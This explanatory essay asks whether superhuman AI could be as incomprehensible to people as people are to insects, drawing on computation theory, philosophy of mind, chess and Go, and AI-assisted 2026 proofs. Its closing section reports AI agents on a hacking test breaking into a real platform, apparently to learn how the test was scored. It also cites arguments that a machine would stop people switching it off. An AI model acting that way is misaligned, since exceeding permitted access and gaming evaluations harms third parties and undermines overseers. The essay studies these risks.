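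Two networks could also represent the same things but reason about them differently. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports this for language models with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters. The models were most alike in the stages that process the question, before those that determine the answer, and on hard problems where their reasoning failed. Untrained networks with random weights were more alike than trained ones, scoring 0.864 against 0.612. This suggests much of the similarity comes from a shared design, although the scores use one of the overall measures that Gröger and colleagues distrust.

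Modular addition allows a more direct comparison, because researchers can identify the method a network uses. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) trained an image generator to do the task with pictures of numbers. The generator is a different kind of network from Nanda's, but it also came to use repeating waves and trigonometric identities. However, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites experiments in which changing the training settings led networks to a different mechanism for the same sums. The task therefore makes some methods likely without fully determining which one a network learns.

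Most of the networks in these comparisons learned from human writing and photographs, so they may agree because people chose what to write about and photograph. AlphaZero is an exception because it learned chess only by playing against itself. Nanda and colleagues cite a 2021 study which found that AlphaZero picked up many human chess concepts early in training and later reinvented much of human opening theory. A mind can evidently reach some human ideas without copying them from people. But AlphaZero went on to play far better than any person, and the researchers looked only for concepts that people already had, so they could have missed others.

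## Whether some thoughts are beyond human understanding

AlphaZero may use ideas about chess that no person has had, but someone might be able to explain them to us, whereas nobody could explain chess to a beetle. If people can learn anything a machine can think, given enough time and help, we are not in the beetle's position. The theory of computation provides a good argument that we aren't.

### Universal computation

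In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing broke down what a person does when calculating with pencil and paper. The person reads the symbol in one square of a long strip of paper and consults a list of rules. For each symbol, the list gives a symbol to write in its place, a direction to move, and the rule to use next. For example, adding 1 to a binary number takes very few rules. The person starts at the right-hand end and moves left, changing each 1 to 0, until they reach a 0 or a blank square, where they write 1 and stop. These rules turn 1011 (eleven) into 1100 (twelve).

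Other calculations need other lists, but a list of rules is itself a string of symbols, so it can go on the strip too. Turing wrote one fixed list for reading and carrying out any other list. Anyone who follows it can do any calculation that rules of this kind can describe, given enough time and paper. This property is called universality. In 1996 the mathematician Yurii Rogozhin published a universal list with only 22 rules.

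Other mathematicians of the 1930s defined step-by-step calculation quite differently from Turing, but their definitions turned out to cover exactly the same problems. Most computer scientists therefore accept the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that Turing's machines can carry out every step-by-step calculation. A quantum computer could solve some problems much faster, but an ordinary computer could also solve them, given enough time. Theorists have described "hypercomputers" that could solve problems Turing's machines can't, as Yampolskiy (2019) notes in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, but nobody knows how to build one.

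A language model works by a very long series of multiplications and additions, so someone with all its parameters on paper could work out its next word by hand. The same goes for any AI system that runs on a computer, however intelligent. Insects can't carry out such a calculation. Bees have learned particular rules through dozens of rewarded trials, but nobody has taught a bee to read a rule and follow it.

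In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses universality to reject the idea that future AIs would be as incomprehensible to us as we are to dogs or snails. He compares Turing's machines with finite automata, which have a fixed number of internal states and nothing to write on. An automaton with 100 states loses count if hundreds of brackets are open at once, so it can't check whether every opening bracket in a line has a closing one, while a Turing machine can because it writes the count down.

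Aaronson points out that above a certain threshold, every machine can simulate every other, and they differ only in speed. We therefore shouldn't expect other machines to be as far beyond Turing's as Turing's are beyond automata. A person who thought ten thousand times as fast as we do would be impressive, he writes, but we could still understand what happened by replaying it "in extreme slow motion".

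### Thirty-two million years of arithmetic

The simulation argument assumes unlimited time and paper. A person doing one step a second without sleeping would take about 32 million years to finish a calculation of 10^15 steps. On Carlsmith's central estimate, a computer that matched the human brain would perform that many operations every second, so working through one minute of its thinking by hand would take nearly two billion years.

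To identify tasks people can't learn, Yampolskiy suggests checking whether a task would fit into 120 years, a generous human lifespan. At one step a second, a person could complete about 3.8 billion steps in that time. A processor that did two billion steps a second would need about two seconds. An existing language model with 70 billion parameters performs roughly 140 billion operations for each token it produces, which would take a person about 4,400 years by hand at one operation a second.

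In his paper on incomprehensibility, Yampolskiy also uses the theory of automata to argue against the universality argument. Computer scientists rank types of machine in a hierarchy, where types with more usable memory can recognise patterns that lower types cannot. A person with unlimited time and paper belongs at the top in theory, but he argues that people actually hold about seven items in short-term memory, and that a machine that held a trillion would seem to us to have infinite capacity. In his view, people would not understand some of its explanations because the two "are simply not in the same class of automata".

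Every physical computer, including Yampolskiy's trillion-item machine, is strictly a finite automaton because its memory is limited. His machine is therefore in no higher theoretical class than a person with a notebook. But this also weakens Aaronson's argument, since no real machine is strictly above his threshold. Real machines differ in size, and a big enough difference can have the same practical effect as a difference in class. For example, a machine with a trillion states can keep track of brackets nested too deeply for a machine with 100.

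So far the trillion items are hypothetical, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed to hold only about six words in mind at once.

### Following steps without understanding them

In his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that people can understand anything that can be explained, which is a stronger claim than Aaronson's. The astronomer Martin Rees had suggested that some aspects of reality might be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replies that if our brains lack only speed or memory, computers can make up the difference, as pencil and paper have for centuries. If they lack something else, he thinks Rees's suggestion amounts to claiming that part of the world has no explanation, which he considers no better than believing in the supernatural.

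Deutsch's claim doesn't follow from universal computation, because someone can carry out every step of a calculation without understanding it. The philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and following written rules for answering questions in Chinese. The people outside get sensible replies, but the man doesn't know what his replies mean. Searle concluded that computers don't understand anything either, which many philosophers dispute. Some say the room as a whole understands Chinese, but they generally agree that the man doesn't.

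Anyone simulating a superintelligence by hand would be in the same position. If all eight billion people alive divided the 10^15 steps in one second of the machine's thought perfectly among themselves, and each did one step a second, they would finish in about 35 hours. None of them would need to know what the thought was about. Computers would finish sooner, but doing the arithmetic faster wouldn't make anyone understand the result.

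Deutsch distinguishes running a program from understanding it. He treats explaining things as a further ability, which he thinks people gained in a single jump and a true AI would also have. But then he needs a separate reason to think this ability has no limits, and his remark about the supernatural doesn't provide one. Chimpanzees can't understand quantum theory, but that doesn't make it supernatural. Something could likewise have a natural explanation that other minds can grasp but humans can't.

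The best evidence for Deutsch's view is that people have come to understand many things our ancestors had no need to understand, such as the insides of stars. In *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, Chomsky (2014) accepts that the search for better explanations may go on forever, but replies that "infinite is of course not the same as limitless". An infinite set can still leave things out, as the infinite set of English sentences leaves out Greek ones.

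### When the full explanation is too long

Turing broke every calculation into steps simple enough for anyone to follow. A calculation can still be hard to understand because it has too many steps, and a single step, such as changing a 1 to a 0, doesn't mean much. To understand a long calculation, a person needs a shorter account made of larger, meaningful steps. *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* (2026) argues that some machine strategies can't be reduced to such an account. If so, people could check that a strategy had worked without ever understanding how the machine reached it.

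Explanations can vary enormously in length even within one game. Yampolskiy gives the example of a chess program that explains a queen sacrifice by showing that it forces checkmate in 12 moves. A complete explanation has to cover every reply the opponent could make on 11 turns. If the opponent has two legal replies each time, there are 2,048 lines of play to check, which a patient player could do in a few days. With 30 replies each time, there are about 18 quadrillion. People could still understand the second case if somebody noticed a general reason why none of the replies help, but there might be no such reason.

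Yampolskiy thinks advanced AI will make some decisions that it can't explain both accurately and comprehensibly. He imagines a network that approves mortgages by weighing a hundred facts about each applicant. An explanation that gives only the two most important facts leaves out 98 others that might have changed the decision, while one that gives all hundred with their weights is just a copy of the network. One could rewrite any network as a huge list of "if" statements, but he says this would make it "human-readable not human-understandable".

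One argument that some of an AI's decisions would be beyond human understanding relies on counting. There are 2^N strings of N binary digits but only 2^N − 1 shorter strings, so no method can shorten every string without losing information. If decisions are like strings, some have no explanation shorter than the full calculation. This is correct, but strings that can't be shortened have no pattern to exploit, and an AI usually succeeds by finding patterns. The argument therefore doesn't show that the decisions we care about would lack a shorter explanation.

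Yampolskiy also requires explanations to be 100% accurate, and hardly any human explanation is. An engineer understands why a bridge stands up without knowing the position of every atom. The two-fact mortgage explanation is bad because it leaves out facts that could change the decision. Some machine decisions may depend on thousands of small factors that all matter, and people would be unable to understand those decisions in any useful sense.

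### Minds that cannot form the right concept

A better memory would make a long explanation easier to follow, but some philosophers think we may face a limit that better memory wouldn't remove. McGinn (1989), in *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?*, calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a property or theory if the mind's ways of forming concepts could never let it grasp that property or theory. Monkeys are presumably closed to the concept of an electron, and armadillos to elementary arithmetic. Human minds are also products of biology, so McGinn sees no reason to expect them to be open to everything.

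McGinn thinks humans cannot understand how brains produce consciousness. Through introspection we can observe our experiences, but not how they depend on the brain. When we examine a brain, we find only things laid out in space, and he argues that nothing of that sort could explain the connection. Scientists can introduce new concepts to explain what they observe in brains, but they introduce only the concepts they need to explain physical events. If these are our only routes to the answer, we will never reach it, even though it involves nothing supernatural.

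McGinn argues that greater general intelligence wouldn't help us solve the mind-body problem. However large our descendants' brains become, they won't be able to solve it if they form concepts the way we do. A mind that formed concepts very differently, perhaps as we do in mathematics, might solve it easily. If he is right, a human mind running a million times faster still couldn't solve the problem, but a machine with the right structure might understand something that no person could.

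Chomsky reaches a similar view from genetics. The genes that let us grow arms and legs also prevent us from growing wings, and he expects mental abilities to work the same way. Rats can't learn a maze whose solution depends on prime numbers, however much training they get, because they lack the concept. He thinks every species has its own mysteries, and that "some differently structured intelligence" might find ours simple.

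Wolpert (2022), in *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, tries to use the comparison with animals to estimate how likely it is that humans lack abilities needed to understand physical reality. Every other species lacks such abilities. If something has been true in all of n cases, a simple statistical rule gives a chance of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that it will be true in the next. With billions of species, this makes it almost certain that humans lack them too. Wolpert admits that this is crude. The same rule would make it almost certain that humans can't write, because no other species can.

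Wolpert's evolutionary argument is better. Brains use a lot of energy, so natural selection should give a species only the abilities that are worth the energy they use, plus any that arise as side effects. It would be lucky if the abilities that helped people survive on the savanna were also enough to understand the universe. This makes it plausible that human understanding has limits, but doesn't identify any.

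### Dennett's reply

*The Brain and its Boundaries* (Dennett, 1991) reviews McGinn's book on consciousness. Dennett accepted that some things might always be beyond human understanding, but thought McGinn had given up on consciousness far too quickly. Monkeys can't understand the answer to a question about electrons, but they can't understand the question either, so "the monkey isn't baffled, not even a little bit". People do understand questions about consciousness. Dennett asked for an example of a creature that could definitely understand a question but never its answer.

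Young children come close to being an example of a mind that can ask a question but never understand the answer. They can ask where babies come from years before they could follow an answer about DNA, but they grow up, so the limit isn't permanent. Dennett's point counts against McGinn's claim about consciousness, but it can't rule out limits in general. If we couldn't understand some questions or their answers, we would be no more baffled by them than a monkey is, and would have no sign that anything was missing.

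Dennett also points out that people don't rely on their brains alone. He doubts that anyone could grasp long division, let alone calculus, without something to write on. Wolpert replies to this kind of argument that tools have clearly enlarged our original abilities but may not have added new kinds of ability. All human mathematics consists of finite strings of symbols, much like the sentences we speak, and he suspects that this reflects how our minds work more than how reality works. Turing's definition of computation also assumes finite strings of symbols. But Wolpert admits that he can't say what a different mathematics would be like.

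Dennett's last argument is that if people can understand every sentence of their language, they should understand the ones that state the solution. But some sentences are too long to read, and others may need words for concepts we can't acquire.

People can also use a theory they never find intuitive. Chomsky recalls that Newton thought it absurd for one body to act on another across empty space, although his theory of gravity required it. Physicists eventually stopped asking for a mechanism and settled for a theory they could understand. In *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, Vlerick and Boudry (2017) similarly argue against McGinn that being unable to grasp an explanation intuitively doesn't imply being unable to state it.

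### DragonGod's argument

DragonGod, a user of the forum LessWrong, applied these ideas to the insect comparison. DragonGod thinks an ordinary person is closer in kind to the best possible superintelligence than to a honeybee. In DragonGod's view, minds became universal learners somewhere between bees and people, and no higher kind of learner is possible. A superintelligence might have more speed, memory and attention, but a person could use paper or a computer to handle any concept too big for working memory. DragonGod accepts that an ant's brain may be a universal computer in principle, but replies that nobody can teach an ant to use it as one.

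One commenter asked whether a person with an IQ of 70 is universal, then 80, then 90, and where universality begins. If there is a sharp threshold, some people are presumably below it. If there isn't, people can be more or less universal, and a machine might be more universal than any of us. This is a good objection to the idea that learning ability jumps suddenly. It doesn't affect the argument from universal computation, because following 22 rules takes very little intelligence.

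Another commenter asked which part of the argument a chimpanzee couldn't have made about ants shortly before humans appeared. Chimpanzees can't make arguments, which is some evidence that people have crossed a threshold, but the question shows how hard it would be to recognise a further threshold without having crossed it.

A third agreed with DragonGod that no higher kind of mind exists, but still thought the ant comparison was about right as a measure of "effective cognitive power". That seems reasonable, because two minds can be of the same kind even if one solves problems in an afternoon that the other couldn't solve in a million years.

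### Concepts that only a machine has

In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) ask whether language models already use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. They propose looking for patterns inside a model that researchers can reliably locate and alter to change its behaviour, but that nobody can describe. They haven't found one yet, but researchers have mostly searched for things they can already name, such as truthfulness or refusal.

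Pierucci and colleagues also argue that a great many such concepts are possible. Ten units that can each be on or off have 1,024 possible states, and the number of ways to divide those states into two groups has 309 digits. No one could describe them all. But they accept that a network would use hardly any of these divisions, and the same arithmetic applies to human brains.

A pattern that nobody can describe yet might turn out to be familiar, as the trigonometry in Nanda's network did. To show that people could never understand a concept, researchers would have to rule out every future explanation, and it is hard to see how they could.

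### Which gaps the arguments affect

Because computation is universal, a person with unlimited time and paper could work out any answer a computer could, by simulating its operations. A beetle couldn't do this even with unlimited time, so the comparison with insects fails on this point. Machines could still reach answers that people couldn't work out in any feasible time. Their thinking could also be structured differently from human thinking, since a person who simulates a machine's operations on paper doesn't think by means of them. The person could even finish the simulation without understanding any of it.

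Yampolskiy's argument about memory supports a difference in reach. The unexplainable decisions he describes would also create a difference in understanding, though better summaries might reduce it. McGinn and Chomsky argue for a difference in understanding that comes from the mind's structure, which extra speed wouldn't remove. Dennett's argument makes such a difference less likely, but only for questions we can already ask. DragonGod argues mainly against a difference in structure, which leaves room for an enormous difference in reach. Only Deutsch's claim would rule out a permanent difference in understanding, and it depends on people having no limits of the kind McGinn describes.

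## What people have understood of superhuman machine results

Bees learn from rewards and from watching other bees, but no insect is known to have learned anything from an explanation. If the gap between superhuman machines and people were like the gap between people and insects, we would expect people to learn very little from the machines' best work. Programs have been better than any person at chess for about twenty years and at Go for nearly ten, and in 2026 AI systems solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. People have learned a lot from some of these results and, so far, much less from others.

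### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Researchers had already found familiar human ideas inside the chess program AlphaZero. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (preprint 2023, journal 2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for unfamiliar ones and tried to teach them to people.

AlphaZero represents each position as a point in its internal space, and Schut's team treated a concept as a direction in that space. Before each move, AlphaZero compares ways the game could continue. The team took the continuation AlphaZero rated best and a clearly worse one from the same position, then searched for a direction that separated the two.

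This produced far more directions than anyone could teach, so the researchers filtered them in two ways. They trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on example positions for each concept, and kept the concept only if that version then chose better moves in new positions. The other filter kept only concepts that fitted AlphaZero's own games better than games between strong human players.

Four top grandmasters each tried to find the best moves in positions that illustrated the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's choices, and finally tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four scored higher in the final round than in the first, by 6 to 42 percentage points. Each round had only about a dozen positions, so the smallest gain is about one extra correct answer. The study also had no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves.

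Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero may have knowledge that is beyond ours but "ultimately not beyond human grasp". That seems right for the concepts they taught. But their first filter removed every concept that a weaker player couldn't learn from examples, so if AlphaZero has ideas that nobody could teach us, the filter would have removed them before the grandmasters took part.

Like the honeybees in the Y-shaped maze, the grandmasters learned from examples, and nobody had to put the concepts into words for them. The patterns were much subtler, but the grandmasters needed far fewer examples than the bees' 60 trials, presumably because they already knew so much about chess.

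### How professional Go changed

Evidence from Go covers many more people. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional players from 1950 to 2021. It used a superhuman program to compare the estimated chance of winning after each move with the chance after the move the program would have made. This took 58 billion simulated game patterns, or about 10,000 for each move.

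Professional Go players made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. They also played more moves that nobody had recorded before, and these became more closely associated with good play. Shin and colleagues suggest that the programs prompted players to give up traditional strategies and explore new ones.

A player can memorise a strong move without knowing why it is strong, and the move scores the same on a measure of move quality either way. Other things also changed in those years, including how easily professionals could practise online. Still, players now make better decisions in a game that people had studied for centuries, and learning from machines is the most obvious explanation.

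### Checking a proof and understanding it

Mathematics is a better place than Go to find out what people can learn from machines, because a proof is supposed to show why something is true, while a good move in Go doesn't come with a reason. But people can accept a proof and learn very little from it. They may know it is correct only because a reliable program has checked it, or they may have followed it line by line without being able to prove anything similar, as students often do. They learn more if they understand its idea well enough to use it on another problem.

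In 1976, long before modern AI, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that countries with a common border never match. They showed that a smallest possible counterexample would have to contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries, and that none of those arrangements could occur in a smallest counterexample. The second part took more than a thousand hours of computing, and no person could realistically have done it by hand.

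The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in 1979 that if nobody can survey a proof, believing it is more like trusting an experiment. Most mathematicians accepted the theorem anyway. Mathematicians later cut the list to 633 arrangements, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version of the proof that a proof-checking program could verify from beginning to end.

People understood much of Appel and Haken's proof of the four color theorem. Appel and Haken devised the strategy themselves, and others could easily see why the theorem follows if every arrangement on the list passes the computer's check. But nobody had an explanation of why they all pass that was much shorter than checking them one by one. In 2026 AI systems supplied much of the strategy too, so mathematicians sometimes began with less understanding than Appel and Haken had.

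### Two counterexamples

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. On a square grid with a spacing of one unit, each point away from the edge has 4 partners at that distance. With a spacing of a fifth of a unit it has 12, because points 3 steps away along one axis and 4 along the other are also one unit away (3² + 4² = 5²). In the best grids, the number of partners per point grows with n, but more slowly than any fixed power of n, even n^0.01. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do substantially better.

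An internal model at OpenAI disproved this in May 2026 by finding an infinite family of arrangements in which the number of partners grows like a fixed power of n. Outside mathematicians checked the proof, and nine of them wrote a short version for other people to read. The proof and an overview take up about four pages of Alon, Bloom and colleagues' *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*. The nine trace the proof's crucial ideas to earlier work by other mathematicians, but add that the connection may be clear only "in retrospect".

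People have therefore followed this proof, know where its ideas came from, and have a fair idea of why nobody found it sooner. According to Scientific American, most experts agreed with Erdős and tried to prove him right, and even someone looking for a counterexample would probably have given up on such a long and tedious construction with no sign that it would work. Jacob Tsimerman, one of the nine, said that AIs can "play for longer and in more treacherous waters" than mathematicians. Such patience helps AIs find answers that people would miss, but it doesn't make those answers harder to understand.

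The Jacobian conjecture was disproved in July. It concerns polynomial maps, which take in several numbers and return equally many, using only addition and multiplication. For example, one such map turns (x, y) into (x + y², y), and subtracting y² from the first number undoes it. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks space near each point. If the determinant is never zero, the map can be undone close to any point. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, a single polynomial map undoes the original everywhere.

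Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions that came out of work with the AI model Claude Fable. Checking it requires multiplying out the determinant to confirm that it is constant, then confirming that two different points end up in the same place. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) does this in Isabelle, a program that checks proofs. Others did it on the day of the announcement in Lean, a programming language with the same purpose.

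The mathematician Terence Tao published *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) a day later. He noted that the counterexample was extremely quick to verify, but a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it. Following every step of the check explains almost nothing, because the steps are just arithmetic. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen found simple properties that explain which products of variables appear in the formula, but they could not explain the numbers in front of those products, which they left as an open problem.

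### Permanents and determinants

On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the 1970s about two ways of turning a square grid of numbers into a single number. For a grid with a and b in the top row and c and d below, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Larger grids follow the same pattern with many more products, about 2.4 billion billion for a 20 × 20 grid. The minus signs in the determinant allow shortcuts, so a computer can calculate it for a grid that size in only a few thousand operations. The conjecture was that the permanent has no comparable shortcut.

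Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives the exact bounds. Leaving out a constant, Anthropic's proof shows that computing the permanent of an n × n grid takes at least about n^((log n)^(1/3)) additions and multiplications. The exponent grows with n, so the total eventually exceeds every fixed power of n, such as n¹⁰⁰. OpenAI's bound is slightly weaker, with 1/4 in place of 1/3. The best known method takes about 2^n operations, far more than either bound, so the number actually needed is still unknown.

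A day after the release, Aaronson could describe the proofs only in outline. Both seem to compress a calculation cleverly and then use diagonalisation, a nineteenth-century technique. A mathematician goes through a list of everything that might do a job and builds something that differs from each item in at least one place, so it can't be on the list. Aaronson could see how this avoids one obstacle that had blocked earlier attempts, but he couldn't yet explain how it avoids another.

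The two proofs were unusually long. The Chinese news site ifeng reports in *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026) that Anthropic's paper has 70 pages and 73,000 lines of Lean code, and that OpenAI's has 440,000 lines. Lean had checked Anthropic's proof more strictly than any journal would, but according to Zhang (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, no mathematician had yet gone through all of it by hand.

Zhang reports that Tom Gur, a researcher at Cambridge, thinks that the result goes far beyond earlier techniques and provides a powerful tool, but that more study is needed to learn where else it applies. Varun Kanade of Oxford thinks the more famous problem of P versus NP will still need new methods.

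### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is about how regularly the prime numbers are spread. A standard formula predicts about 78,628 primes below a million, and the actual number is 78,498. The error behaves like a sum of waves, one for each of infinitely many points where the zeta function equals zero. Each wave's size grows like x^b, where x is how far one has counted and b is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the point. The hypothesis is that b is always 1/2. If b were 0.6 for even one point, the error would eventually exceed √x by larger and larger amounts.

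In October 2026 an AI proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis that puts b within 3/8 of the right value (Aaronson, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts worked through that proof and made sense of it. On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the full hypothesis that he had found with Claude, but only as about 17 million lines of Lean code.

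The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis says what mathematicians mean by it, and that the code compiles and proves exactly that statement. Several independently written checkers then accepted the proof. Two of these checkers come with a proof, based on standard set theory, that they can't accept a false result.

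Written versions existed, but hardly anyone could have read them. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives their length as about 60,000 pages. Alpöge had at first said more than 250,000, then said this was a joke. At ten minutes a page, reading 60,000 pages would take 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work.

Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, rewrote the proof within five days in about 76,000 lines, less than 1/200 of its original length. Six checkers accepted the new version. It is easier to study, but a person could read all 76,000 lines and still not see why the argument works.

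People do understand the proof's overall plan. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, an online guide, divides it into three parts. The first shows that, throughout certain very long stretches of numbers, a weighted count of primes can't exceed its expected value by much more than √x. The second shows that a point with b above 1/2 would eventually make the count exceed that limit, so no such point exists. The third rules out points with b below 1/2, because a known symmetry pairs each of them with a point with b above 1/2.

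Almost all the difficulty is in the first part, establishing the ceiling. The proof does this with chains of about √x theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide to the argument with help from Claude and two other AI systems. The guide reduces the ceiling to thirteen simpler statements but doesn't prove them. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation of the rest of the proof, but doesn't derive the ceiling either. Twelve days after the release, mathematicians could explain why the ceiling implies the Riemann hypothesis, but had no complete account in ordinary mathematics of why the ceiling holds.

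Some mathematicians objected to releasing a proof in this state. Brian Conrad called it "frankly completely outrageous" for Alpöge to publish something he didn't fully understand. The number theorist Frank Calegari quotes this remark and disagrees with it in *Initial Thoughts on RH*, a 2026 post on his blog, Persiflage. He argues that a proof used to exist only if its author understood it, and that this is no longer true. He writes, "Now the work on RH can begin," and compares Alpöge to someone who found a book and took it off the shelf for everyone to read.

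A commenter on Calegari's post pointed out that nobody understands the whole classification of finite simple groups either, although mathematicians accept the proof, which runs to thousands of pages by many authors. But those authors understood the parts they wrote, while Alpöge's proof may have contained parts that no person had understood when he released it.

Releasing only the code avoided the risk of a mismatch between the code and a written proof. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the written proof and the Lean proof of an earlier OpenAI result on the equations of fluid flow did not correspond. Someone who followed the written proof would have learned a different argument from the one the computer had checked.

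In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Tao listed three AI-assisted proofs announced on the same day "in decreasing order" of how well people understood them. A human-readable proof about fluids came first, and the proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis came last.

### Old methods in new combinations

None of these proofs seems to depend on a kind of mathematics that people can't learn. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador recalls Tao saying in March that such a problem would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between existing areas. Zador writes that, as far as mathematicians can yet tell, the problem didn't need a new type of mathematics. Zador, a neuroscientist, compares Claude's approach to the way Deep Blue beat Kasparov by searching further ahead than any person could.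 That comparison is rather loose, because Alpöge guided the work for months and what happened may be close to the new connection Tao described. Torres reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio thinks the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years.

Henry Yuen describes a similar case on a smaller scale. In 2016 Yuen proved part of a result in quantum computing, and an OpenAI model has since proved the rest. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen writes that the new proof starts where the 2016 paper stopped and uses tricks that specialists in two other fields probably knew between them. Yuen presumes the proof is correct because of the Lean version, but needs time to digest it, and finds the model's record of its reasoning "interesting but opaque".

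This looks like a difference in breadth of knowledge. A system that knows the methods of many fields can find a combination that no specialist would have tried, and specialists can then learn it one piece at a time. They did this for unit distances and are trying to do it for the Riemann hypothesis. After two weeks, it is too early to tell whether they will succeed. Torres reports that Aaronson expected distilling the ideas to take years.

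Far stronger systems might differ in ways that no result from 2026 could show. People had stated every one of these questions precisely before a machine answered it. A list of solved human problems would not include any machine discoveries that we couldn't state. The 2026 systems also learned their mathematics from human writing, so it isn't surprising that their proofs use methods people recognise. AlphaZero didn't learn from people, but it plays games whose rules fit on a page.

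A stronger machine might also be better at explaining its results. Rubinstein already relies on AI systems to help explain a proof that an AI helped to find, and a system that found a much harder proof might be able to explain it much more clearly. The four grandmasters improved even though they had only AlphaZero's moves to learn from.

Even with a good teacher, people need time to understand machine results. Torres notes that in October OpenAI released 377 mathematical results at once, most of them from a single prompt. If a team of experts needed a month to understand each one, the whole set would take them more than 31 years, and machines would have produced many more by then.

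## What the gap would mean for human safety

A machine whose best work people struggle to understand could still be harmless or very useful. Some writers expect a disaster instead, and often explain why by pointing to how people treat insects.

### The anthill argument

In an October 2015 reply to a teacher on Reddit, reprinted in the Future of Life Institute's *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*, the physicist Stephen Hawking wrote that the real risk with AI is competence, not malice. You probably don't step on ants out of hatred, he wrote, but if you are in charge of a hydroelectric project and there is an anthill in the area to be flooded, "too bad for the ants". The physicist Max Tegmark gives the same example in Scientific American's *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover*, and explains that "your goals weren't aligned with the goals of the ants".

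The argument has three premises: the machine is far more able than people, its aims conflict with ours, and it has the power to act on them. Comparing people with insects supports only the first. Hawking adds the conflict by placing the anthill in the flood zone, and the power by putting the reader in charge of the dam. An equally clever reader who cared about ants might move the anthill first, and one with no control over the dam couldn't flood it at all.

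The case for conflicting aims therefore has to rest on other arguments. Bostrom argues that almost any aim is easier to achieve with more resources and less interference. A machine that pursued its aim without limit would have a reason to take what people need and to stop them switching it off. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that companies can't reliably choose a machine's aims. A critical review in Understanding AI, *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, quotes their warning that "You don't get what you train for". Yudkowsky and Soares compare training with evolution, which gave peacocks tails that make it harder to escape from predators. Neither argument depends on how much more intelligent than people the machine is, so both could apply to one that is only slightly cleverer.

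### Predicting the winner but not the moves

People who think a superintelligence would defeat humanity often say they can't describe how, because they aren't superintelligent. A chess novice playing Garry Kasparov would have to say much the same, even though it sounds like an evasion. She can be almost certain that she will lose, but she can't predict his moves. If she could, she would play as well as he does by making the moves she expected him to make.

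In *Belief in Intelligence*, on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky explains how someone can predict the outcome of a chess game without being able to predict the moves. Believing that Kasparov is the better player means predicting that the game will end in one of the many positions where he has won, whichever moves lead there. Yudkowsky compares this to a friend driving him to the airport in an unfamiliar city. The passenger can't predict a single turn but is confident of arriving, and would be just as confident if the friend lived on the other side of town.

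So someone can have good reason to expect a machine to win without knowing its plan, but only if they know what it wants. The novice knows that Kasparov is trying to checkmate her, and the passenger knows that the friend wants her to catch the flight. If the passenger didn't know where the friend wanted to go, knowing that the friend drives well wouldn't help her predict where she would end up. To predict that a superintelligence would defeat us, we would need a reason to think that it wanted something it could get only at our expense.

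The novice also knows that Kasparov will keep to the rules. The Arbital wiki page *Cognitive uncontainability* says that a novice can't imagine everything a chess program might do on the board, but knows it won't reach out and knock the board over. More general systems are harder to confine. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a real platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and found that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored, which would make the break-in a by-product of another aim, like the flooding of the anthill.

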